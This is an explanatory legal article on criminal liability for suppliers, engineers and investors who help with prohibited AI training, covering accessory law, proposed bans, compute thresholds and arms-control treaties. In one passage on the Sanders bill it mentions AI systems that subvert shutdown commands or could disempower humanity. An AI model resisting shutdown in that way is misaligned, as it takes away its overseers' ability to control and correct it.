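# Criminal liability for helping prohibited AI development

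## How the law punishes people who help others commit a crime

Criminal liability for helping prohibited AI development concerns people who supply a developer with chips, computing power, labour or money for an AI system that the law forbids anyone to build. Such bans are few, and most are still proposals, so working out how the law would treat these helpers means reasoning from older rules about helping with other crimes. Those rules rest on the idea that a person can be responsible for a crime he did not carry out himself, as Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

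The principal is the person who commits the offence, here the developer who trains the banned system. An accessory is a person whom the law punishes for helping or encouraging someone else to commit an offence.

### A developer and four helpers

Suppose a country makes it a crime to carry out a training run (the computation that produces an AI model from data) of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without a licence. This kind of limit on the total number of operations is called a compute threshold. The statute mentions only the person who carries out the training run.

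A developer without a licence trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. About 0.7 × 10^26 of them run on chips bought from a distributor. The other 0.5 × 10^26 run on capacity rented from a cloud provider, whose customers use its computers remotely. Neither share alone exceeds the limit. An engineer employed by the developer divides the work between the two sites and restarts the run when it fails. An investor provided the money eight months before the run began. Chips and rented capacity are both dual-use, meaning they have lawful civilian uses as well as prohibited ones. Both suppliers charged their usual prices.

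These facts fix what each person did. They leave open what each of them knew about the licence and the size of the run.

### Conduct and state of mind

A prosecutor normally has to prove two things against any accused person. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what the accused did or failed to do. The mental element (*mens rea*) is what the accused intended, knew or disregarded at the time. A burglar's conduct already looks criminal, but the distributor delivered boxes for payment, as it does every week, and nobody could tell from the delivery alone whether a crime was under way. Arguments about suppliers are therefore mostly about the mental element.

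Lawyers rank mental states by how much blame they carry. A distributor that sells chips because it wants the unlicensed training run to happen acts with purpose. If it only wants the sale but is aware that the customer has no licence and is about to exceed the limit, it acts with knowledge. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, for example by selling after the customer has twice dodged a question about the size of its cluster. Negligence carries the least blame, and applies when the distributor never thought about the risk but a careful trader would have.

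The difference between these levels of fault can decide a case. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a lawyers' guide to crimes involving generative AI, recounts how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted, apparently because it did not think the company's knowledge and inaction amounted to recklessness.

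Two other terms do not fit neatly on the ladder. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and many courts treat it as knowledge. "Willfully", a word common in American regulatory crimes, including export-control offences, can require that the accused knew both the facts and that the act was unlawful.

Some criminal codes set a default mental state for offences that name none. Under section 15 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998), only intentional conduct is punishable unless the law expressly includes negligence. Under section 16, a person who is unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lacks intention. A developer who miscounts and honestly believes that its run will stop at 0.9 × 10^26 operations would therefore commit no intentional offence in Germany. American law typically sets a higher standard for accessories than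 for principals. According to Just Security, an accessory must act with purpose, and merely knowing about the crime is not enough, although how much knowledge and help courts require in practice is contested.

### Five routes to liability

**Joint commission** makes everyone involved a principal. vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* gives the textbook example for England, in which two people attack a third. The prosecutor must prove that each took part in committing the offence itself, with the required mental element, and that the offence occurred or at least got as far as a punishable attempt. For AI training, the line between principal and helper is hard to draw. The person at the keyboard looks like a principal if "training" a model means operating the run, but more like a helper if it means deciding to go ahead with the run and paying for it. A drafter could settle this by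 defining "training".

A related rule applies to people who commit a crime through someone else. A manager who gets an unsuspecting employee to start an illegal run is punishable as though he had started it himself. Section 25 of the German code covers committing an offence "through another", and American federal law has an equivalent rule for anyone who wilfully causes a prohibited act.

**Aiding and abetting** is the usual name for an accessory's help or encouragement. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), a guide to the federal rule for the US Congress, gives the usual American test. The accused must associate himself with the venture, take part in it wanting to bring it about, and act to make it succeed. He must also know of the offence in advance, early enough to back out. Being present, or being close to the principal, is not enough.

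Someone must also actually commit the offence. The prosecutor must prove this, but need not convict the principal or even identify him. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for aiding a man whom a jury had acquitted of the same offence. So a chip distributor could in principle face trial even if nobody ever finds out who was behind the shell company that bought the chips, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that a run above the limit took place.

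German law reaches a similar result through different rules. Section 29 of the *Criminal Code* makes each participant answerable for his own guilt, regardless of anyone else's. But section 27 punishes a person who intentionally assists another in the *intentional* commission of an unlawful act, so both the helper's intention and the main offender's must be proved. In the case of the developer who miscounted, a cloud provider that had read the meters correctly and knew the run was heading past the limit still could not be an aider under section 27, because the developer did not commit an intentional offence.

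Help normally has to come before or during an offence to count as aiding it. Under US federal law, someone who knows that a crime has been committed and helps the offender avoid arrest or trial commits the separate offence of being an accessory after the fact, which generally carries at most half the principal's maximum sentence. Several courts have held, however, that a getaway driver aids a bank robbery, because carrying the money away is part of the crime. By the same logic, a firm that only stores a model after training could be aiding an offence if an AI ban covers keeping the finished model, but not if it covers only training.

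The law of **conspiracy** punishes people for agreeing to commit a crime. According to FLETC, the US government's training body for law enforcement officers, the general federal offence requires two or more people to intentionally agree to violate federal law or defraud the United States, and then an overt act to further the agreement. The planned crime need not happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020) explains that if it does, the conspirators can be punished for both the conspiracy and the crime, whereas an attempt merges into the completed offence. The agreement is hard to prove against a supplier, because a contract to deliver chips is not enough. A prosecutor would need evidence of a further understanding that the buyer would use the chips to break the law.

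**Attempt** covers a principal who tries and fails. The German code requires a direct and immediate step towards the offence as the offender pictures it. If a developer launches a run meant to reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations but loses power at 0.8 × 10^26, the run has not crossed the threshold, so attempt may be the only charge available. German law always punishes attempts at serious offences, meaning those with a minimum sentence of at least a year's imprisonment, but it punishes attempts at lesser offences only where the statute expressly provides for it. Section 30 of the code punishes agreeing with another person to commit an offence only if the offence is serious. An AI ban with a maximum of ten years in prison and no minimum would be a lesser offence, so people who merely agreed to break it would commit no crime under that section.

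A **facilitation offence** is a separate crime of giving a defined kind of help. The helper is the principal of this offence, and the prosecutor must prove the conduct and mental state named in the statute. One example is the Travel Act, a US statute against using interstate commerce for certain unlawful activities. Prosecutors used it against the managers of Backpage.com, an advertising site, for facilitating prostitution. According to Just Security, the convictions were technically not secondary liability, although the government had to prove much the same intent. Whether the main offence must occur depends on the statute's wording. England's Serious Crime Act 2007 created separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which, according to PastPaperHero, a study-aid site, can apply even if the crime never takes place. The chief attraction of such an offence for a legislature worried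 about AI is that it can punish a sale that would help a prohibited training run before the run takes place.

### Why a ban need not mention helpers

The hypothetical statute mentions only the person who trains the AI system. In most countries, people who help that person could still be liable, because a general accessory statute applies to other crimes even if the laws defining them don't mention it.

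The English rule is the plainest. Section 8 of the *Accessories and Abettors Act 1861*, which is still in force, applies to anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence (one that can go before a jury) under "any Act passed or to be passed". If Parliament made unlicensed AI training an indictable offence, section 8 would apply to it automatically.

Congress did not pass a general rule for punishing helpers until 1909. In 1790 the first Congress made helping with piracy punishable by death, and for more than a century afterwards legislators extended liability to accessories one crime at a time. The general rule is now in the U.S. Code's *Principals* (2011), 18 U.S.C. § 2, under which whoever "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Particular Allegations*, an archived manual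 page, notes that section 2 is not itself an offence. Prosecutors charge the main crime and use section 2 to connect the helper to it.

Section 27 of the German criminal code and Article 25 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), an unofficial bilingual text, also punish helpers, but they require courts to impose a lesser penalty on a person who merely assisted, whereas American and English law expose the helper to the principal's penalty. Under German law, a person who *induces* the crime still faces the full range of penalties. Section 9 of the German code applies German criminal law to help given in Germany with an offence committed abroad, even if the act is not a crime in the country where it was committed.

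These statutes are very broad, but they are applied somewhat less broadly than they are written. The Congressional Research Service describes American accomplices who escape liability because they are much less culpable than the main offender. Either courts interpret the statute to exclude them or prosecutors choose not to charge them. Most of these accomplices are victims, customers or subordinates.

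### Bans without a criminal offence

These rules apply only if breaking the ban is a crime. Many regulatory bans instead let an authority impose an administrative fine, which requires no criminal conviction, and the general accessory statutes do not apply to them. The German code defines an "unlawful act" as one that fulfils the elements of a *criminal* provision. The English Act requires an indictable offence, and the American section requires an offence against the United States.

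Outside criminal law, American courts will not readily hold helpers liable when a statute does not mention them. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.* (2026), a case about surveillance technology sold to China, one plaintiff sued two company executives for aiding and abetting torture under a 1991 statute that allows damages claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The U.S. Supreme Court held in June that the statute does not cover helpers, because it does not mention them. Eight of the nine justices agreed on that result, though two of the eight objected to treating the omission as decisive by itself. Congress therefore has to write civil liability for helpers into a statute, whereas criminal liability for them is the default. The case is an analogy for AI rules rather than a direct precedent, because it concerned damages and not a regulator's fine.

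A regulatory statute can still impose duties directly on suppliers. Helpers may also commit a separate crime. For example, people who agree to deceive the regulator might face a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

### States breach treaties, people commit crimes

An international ban would be a treaty, and treaties bind states. A state that broke it would be responsible to the other parties, and might have to stop the breach and make amends, but this would not by itself make any official, engineer or shareholder guilty of a crime. A person can be guilty only of an offence that already applied to them when they acted, a rule set out in section 1 of the German *Criminal Code*. As an exception to the need for national law, international courts can try individuals directly for a short list of international crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, but the list does not include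 training an AI model.

So states that join a treaty must usually legislate, and they do this in different ways. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Database of Legislation* lists the old American provisions on principals and accessories under the article of the UN convention against organised crime on criminalising participation in a criminal group. For the crimes of the International Criminal Court, Britain instead passed an Act in 2001 with its own definition of an "ancillary offence", which begins with aiding and abetting, according to the University of Nottingham's *Abetting*, a collection of national provisions. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to define and punish offences against the law of nations, and the Supreme Court relied on that clause in the Cisco case when it refused to let judges create new rights to sue over breaches of international norms.

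If the developer's country had joined a treaty against training runs above 10^26 operations but passed no statute, the other parties could hold the country in breach. Its prosecutors could not charge the developer with unlicensed training, and they could not charge the distributor, the cloud provider, the engineer or the investor with aiding it, because there would be no offence to aid.

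## AI development bans in force and proposed

No law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States makes it a crime merely to train a powerful general-purpose AI model. Existing bans cover specific AI uses and tools. Bans that would prohibit a training run because of its size or the finished model's potential capabilities exist only in bills and private treaty drafts.

### What the European Union forbids

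Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them for a short list of purposes, such as inferring employees' emotions at work or manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions. An amendment adds AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the list from 2 December 2026.

Article 5 of the Act does not forbid training a model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company could therefore train a model for a forbidden purpose and breach Article 5 only when it sold or used the model. The ban that comes closest to regulating how developers build AI covers tools that scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet to fill facial recognition databases, but even this ban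 applies only to supplying or using the tool.

The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold, but crossing it is lawful. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The main American bill would require development to stop at the same threshold.

A company that breaches Article 5 faces an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article sets no general mental element. Its ban on manipulation covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can breach it without intending to distort behaviour. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount. A fine may still require at least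 negligence. The EU's Court of Justice held that it did in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, and a court could well read the AI Act the same way.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not mention people who help others breach it. An importer that first brings a forbidden system onto the EU market commits the breach itself, but a firm that rented servers to the system's maker does not. General accessory statutes do not cover that firm either, because they apply only to helping with a crime, and a breach of Article 5 is not a crime.

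In some countries, the gap may be narrower than it looks. Under section 14 of Germany's statute on regulatory offences, everyone who takes part in such an offence commits it. Whether a server company could be fined this way depends on how Germany applies the statute to the AI Act. EU competition law offers another precedent. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for a price-fixing cartel but sold none of the products. The competition rule forbids "agreements" that restrict competition, which is broad enough to cover an organiser. It would be harder to argue that a cloud provider "puts into service" a system that its customer built.

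When EU legislators wanted criminal punishment, they explicitly included helpers. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent, and separately requires them to punish aiding and abetting. Someone who supplies a "nudifying" app to a person he knows will publish the results could then be charged as an accessory, regardless of any fine under Article 5 of the AI Act.

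### A British offence of making the tool

The United Kingdom has used criminal law against one narrow class of AI system. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years' imprisonment and applies only to conduct after it comes into force.

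This is a facilitation offence, so the supplier is a principal and the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone generated an image. The offence also covers development, because a person who fine-tunes an ordinary image model on abuse material has "adapted" a tool, and a person who trains such a tool from scratch has "made" one.

The offence covers tools made or adapted for creating abuse images, so it does not cover a general image model that some users misuse. Defining the offence by the tool's purpose avoids criminalising the whole industry, and it works because tools of this kind have no lawful market. Chips and rented servers do have one, and people who provide them would normally be liable only as accessories to the person who made the tool, under the general rule in the 1861 Act. The legislation also exempts some hosting services.

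### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

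The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less capable systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

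The definition of the banned systems changed in the three weeks before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The sponsors' later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains" and does not mention modification. A model that equals people at a broad range of tasks without surpassing them would meet the earlier definition but not the later one, a large difference for an offence that could carry 20 years in prison.

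The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter from the department before developing or selling advanced AI.

The developer in the earlier example used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twelve times this limit. The cloud provider supplied 0.5 × 10^26 of those operations, which is half the limit in the example but five times the limit in the bill. The provider could see from its own records that one customer had used enough computation to exceed the bill's limit, but not whether the customer had used it all on a single model.

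Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

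Tom's Guide adds that intellectual property and assets associated with a violation could be forfeited. Suppliers might have more reason to fear forfeiture than prison, because American governments can sometimes take property used in a crime without convicting its owner. If "assets" includes rented servers, a cloud provider could lose hardware over a customer's offence. Federal forfeiture law generally protects innocent owners, but they have to prove their innocence.

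#### What the accused would have to know

The prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law, according to Tom's Guide. An executive could therefore be guilty without knowing that a run would pass the limit, if they saw a serious risk that it would and let it continue.

Helpers would be harder to convict. None of the sponsors' summaries mentions assistance, so the general federal statute on aiding and abetting would apply, and it requires more than recklessness. Suppose the executive and the cloud provider's account manager had the same doubts about the same run, and both decided not to ask. The executive could face 20 years in prison, while the account manager would probably be guilty of nothing unless the evidence of deliberate avoidance was strong enough to count as wilful blindness. Congress could make such helpers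 liable by creating a facilitation offence that requires only recklessness, but suppliers could then be imprisoned for sales that they merely had reason to doubt.

The offence as Tom's Guide describes it does not seem to cover a hired engineer, who is not a decision-maker and, as an employee, is not unaffiliated. A prosecutor might still charge him with aiding his employer. His lawyer would answer that Congress chose whom to punish and left junior staff out. That argument has some support in cases where American courts have declined to treat subordinates as accomplices.

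The ban would also cover acquiring or distributing a prohibited system, as well as developing or deploying one. That could apply to an investor who takes over a company to own its model. It would not obviously apply to an investor who provided money eight months before training began, and a distributor of chips does not distribute the AI system that a customer later trains on them.

#### Attempts and circumvention

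In the sponsors' summaries, the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. This wording matters because the United States has no general federal attempt law, so Congress has to criminalise attempts offence by offence. Under it, a developer whose run failed before reaching 10^25 operations could still be guilty. But an attempt ordinarily requires an intention to commit the offence, so recklessness would not be enough for a failed run even if it was enough for a completed one.

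"Circumvent" is more promising for a prosecutor trying to charge helpers. A developer might split one large run into several smaller ones, each below the limit, and combine the results. A consultant who designed this arrangement, or a broker who set up shell companies to hide who was buying the chips, arguably circumvented the pause personally, which would make each of them a principal. A supplier that filled an ordinary order at the ordinary price would not have circumvented the pause.

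The federal aiding statute requires an offence against the United States, and a foreign company that trains a model abroad may not commit one. An American cloud provider that helped the company might then not be liable for aiding. The sponsors would address this by directing the government towards international agreements and export controls. Section 9 of the German Criminal Code avoids the problem for help given in Germany.

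### Other bills

Other members of Congress have preferred civil penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their models down. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. A company in breach would not have to stop training, and nobody could be an accessory because the breach would not be a crime.

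S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment and impose civil penalties on those that did not. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, gives its threshold as more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders bill.

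Tennessee's SB 1493 comes closer than any of these to criminalising training itself. As introduced in December 2025, the bill would make it a felony to "knowingly train" an AI system to, among other things, encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or act as a user's companion. The offence would fall in the state's most serious felony class, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison.

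The Tennessee bill is also unusual in reaching people further up the supply chain. Its definition of training includes developing a large language model knowing that it will be used to teach the forbidden system. A company that knowingly supplied the underlying model for this use would be a principal, so prosecutors would not need accessory law. The definition does not cover chips or computing power, so their suppliers would remain under the ordinary rules for accomplices. The bill's list of purposes is a weakness, because almost any modern chatbot can provide emotional support, and a prosecutor would have to show that somebody knowingly trained it to do so.

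In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and restrict some precursors to superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and very few of those become law. It would not need a clause on helpers, because the 1861 Act would apply to its indictable offences and a similar provision in the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 would apply to any lesser ones. A cloud provider that knowingly helped someone commit an offence could therefore be liable as soon as the law took effect.

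### Draft treaties and international talks

The most detailed private draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. No government has adopted it. The example developer's training run would use 120 times as many operations as the upper limit allows.

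MIRI's draft regulates the hardware and research used in forbidden training runs, so it does not depend on proving that a supplier knew about a run. Anyone holding a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring, and researchers could not work on certain methods for making AI more capable. If a country made it a crime to breach those duties, the owner of a hidden cluster would be guilty of hiding it, even if the cluster had never trained anything, and a researcher would be guilty of doing the banned research rather than of helping whoever used it.

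This makes prosecution easier, but it also exposes many more people to it. Sixteen chips is a small cluster that a university department or modest company could own, and most owners of such clusters have no interest in superintelligence. Someone would also have to decide which papers a research ban covers. Because the draft is a treaty, modelled on arms-control agreements, each party would still have to pass its own criminal law before a court could punish a chip owner or a researcher.

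Extending the definition of crimes against humanity to dangerous AI development would let an international court try individuals directly. The current definition in the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Even a reckless training run is not such an attack, so states would have to amend the statute, and such an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

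Governments have so far negotiated mainly about weapons. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, which gives every participating state an effective veto, and to report to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. A new instrument might do little to cover people who help build banned weapons. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers bans using or transferring the weapons but has no general ban on helping someone else build them. Rules on autonomous weapons would also concern systems that select and attack targets rather than limit the training of general-purpose models.

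The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention requires parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to them. The Council's committee on crime problems has also studied a possible instrument on AI and criminal law, using automated driving as its main example. That work concerns who should be criminally liable when a lawfully built system injures someone, and it offers little guidance on cases where building the system is itself the offence.

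### Whether "superintelligence" is too vague for a criminal law

American courts strike down criminal statutes that don't make clear to ordinary people what they prohibit, or that let prosecutors apply them as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and then decide whether it was risky enough.

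A ban on AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" invites a similar complaint. There is no agreed list of domains, so nobody can say when a system has surpassed humans in most of them. The published definitions also do not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading specialist. Some people would say that existing systems already meet the average-adult standard, but if the standard is a leading specialist, a developer could probably find experts to testify that almost no system meets it.

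The second definition in the Sanders bill is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity by letting it try. A jury would have to rely on experts extrapolating from smaller tests. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be banned, but the one-page summary had the new agency supervise the removal of such abilities. This leaves unclear whether a model that resists shutdown would be banned or whether its developer would only have to remove that ability.

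The vagueness objection is weaker than its supporters tend to claim. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a qualitative standard to real conduct, which is what a jury would do when examining an actual model. European human-rights law is, if anything, more tolerant of vague laws when they apply to professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a licence complained that the law did not define "medicinal product" clearly enough. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint, partly because people in business can take legal advice about the risks of their trade. An AI company with a large legal department would struggle to succeed with the same complaint.

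Requiring prosecutors to prove that the accused knew the system met the definition also protects people who honestly misjudged a borderline case. A recklessness standard would protect them less, since most developers of the largest models would admit to seeing at least some risk.

The vagueness is worst for suppliers, and careful drafting cannot entirely fix this. A model's abilities become apparent during or after training, but suppliers provide chips and computing contracts beforehand, when there is no model to test and even the developer may be unsure what the model will be able to do. A supplier can know that a customer hopes to build superintelligence, but it can hardly know that the customer will succeed.

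A compute threshold avoids most of this. The number of operations follows from the hardware, how heavily it was used and for how long, and engineers can estimate it before the run starts. A supplier can compare an order with the legal limit. Measuring a run can still be difficult, as discussed later, but that is a problem of evidence and leaves the meaning of the law clear.

The threshold is clear but inaccurate, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a wide margin of error. If that pace continued for two years, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^25 operations would take about an eighth as many, and a developer could train such a model lawfully. A developer can also train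 a small model on the outputs of a large one, or improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Neither may count towards the limit, depending on how the statute defines training. An enormous weather model, meanwhile, could cross the threshold without threatening anyone.

A legislature can respond by lowering the limit, as MIRI proposes, or by letting officials revise it. According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, subject to approval by Congress. American drug law already lets officials criminalize more substances by adding them to a list, and the Supreme Court upheld the power to do so temporarily in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Frequent changes would still be awkward for suppliers, because a cloud contract can last for years and a customer's planned run that was lawful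 at signing might cross a newly lowered limit halfway through.

The Sanders bill uses both approaches, and the combination works better during the pause than after it. During the pause, a prosecutor can simply count operations. Once the new department starts issuing charters, unlicensed training would still be a fairly clear breach, and a supplier could protect itself by asking to see the charter. But a chartered company could build something that meets the definition of superintelligence. Its suppliers would have seen a valid government charter, and whether their customer had broken the law would depend only on whether the system exceeded human performance across most domains.

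## Treaty duties not to assist, encourage or induce

States that ban a weapon by treaty usually also promise not to help others get it. The standard wording, not to "assist, encourage or induce", dates from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty modeled on arms-control agreements, like the one MIRI has drafted, can use the same wording.

Such a promise affects a chip distributor or an engineer only through national law, and some of the treaties do not clearly require any.

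### Six versions of the same promise

| Treaty | Who must not help | Whom they must not help | With what | Must the state pass criminal law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making or acquiring nuclear explosives, or control over them | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Articles III and IV | Every member | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Making or acquiring biological weapons | It must "prohibit and prevent" the weapons, but the text mentions neither criminal penalties nor help |
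| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Articles I(1)(d) and VII | Every member | Anyone | Anything the convention forbids a member to do | Yes, including for its citizens abroad |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Articles 1(1)(c) and 9 | Every member | Anyone | Anything the convention forbids a member to do | Yes |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), Articles 1(1)(c) and 9 | Every member | Anyone | Anything the convention forbids a member to do, with an exception for joint military operations | Yes |
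| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Articles 1(1)(e) and 5 | Every member | Anyone | Anything the treaty forbids a member to do, including threatening to use the weapons | Yes |

The 1968 treaty has the narrowest duty. Article I, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist, encourage or induce any "non-nuclear-weapon State" to acquire nuclear weapons. American help with British warheads does not breach this duty, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. Nor does Article I apply to a country without nuclear weapons that helps another build them, although Article III forbids every member to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material or specially designed equipment outside international safeguards. An AI treaty on this pattern would let a few states keep training large models but forbid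 them to help other states do so.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids every member to transfer biological weapons to any recipient whatsoever, but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, that part of the article would not stop a government from teaching a private laboratory to make a weapon. Members have since declared at review conferences that Article III covers recipients below the level of the state, so UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* fairly describes what they now accept when it summarises the article as a promise not to help "anyone".

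Article IV of the same convention leaves each government to choose the "necessary measures" and does not list help among the things to be prevented. Members were still discussing how to carry out the article in 2025. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports from the convention's meetings, remarked that year that a treaty without effective implementation is essentially a declaration of intent.

The chemical convention fixed both problems. A member must not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids, according to the text held by PacLII, an online library of Pacific law. Article VII requires each member to forbid private people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids a member to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. Since members are forbidden to help, they must also make helping a crime for private people and companies. The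 three later treaties in the table use much the same arrangement.

A treaty promise not to help "anyone" also bars members from helping countries that stay outside the treaty. Under the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state that knowingly helps another is responsible only if the other state's act itself breaches international law. A country that never joined a ban on large training runs would not breach international law by carrying one out, so under these rules alone, states that helped it would not be responsible.

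None of the six treaties specifies what the helper must know. This matters a good deal in disputes between governments, because the general rules require knowledge of the circumstances and lawyers disagree about whether to read the same requirement into the treaties. It matters less in criminal trials, because each country supplies its own mental element when it writes the offence.

Members can also leave these treaties. Lithuania left the cluster-munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Mine Ban Convention between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Companies in those countries may still face national laws on mines, but their governments no longer have a duty under the convention to keep those laws.

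### Resolution 1540 and private helpers

Treaties do not bind countries that have not joined them, and the older ones did little about private traders. Both weaknesses became obvious in early 2004, when A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme, admitted to passing on nuclear technology. Pakistan had never joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Malaysia had joined, but Article I did not apply to it because it had no nuclear weapons, and a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya.

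The UN Security Council responded that April with Resolution 1540. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* describes it as a binding decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. It therefore applies to every UN member, whatever treaties that country has joined.

Paragraph 1 forbids governments to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also prohibit attempting any of these activities, taking part in them as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them.

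The paragraph is more explicit about helpers than any of the six treaties. It lists financing, whereas the treaties leave open whether providing money counts as assistance. The engineer, distributor, cloud provider and investor in the earlier example would each have a counterpart in it.

The resolution is less explicit about punishment. Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt prohibitions but doesn't say that these must be criminal, and paragraph 3 accepts "criminal or civil penalties" for breaches of export controls. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Paragraph 2 therefore doesn't cover a contractor working for a government weapons programme, whatever he knows. If the Council copied this definition for AI, the rule wouldn't cover a developer training a banned model under a government contract, or the developer's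 suppliers.

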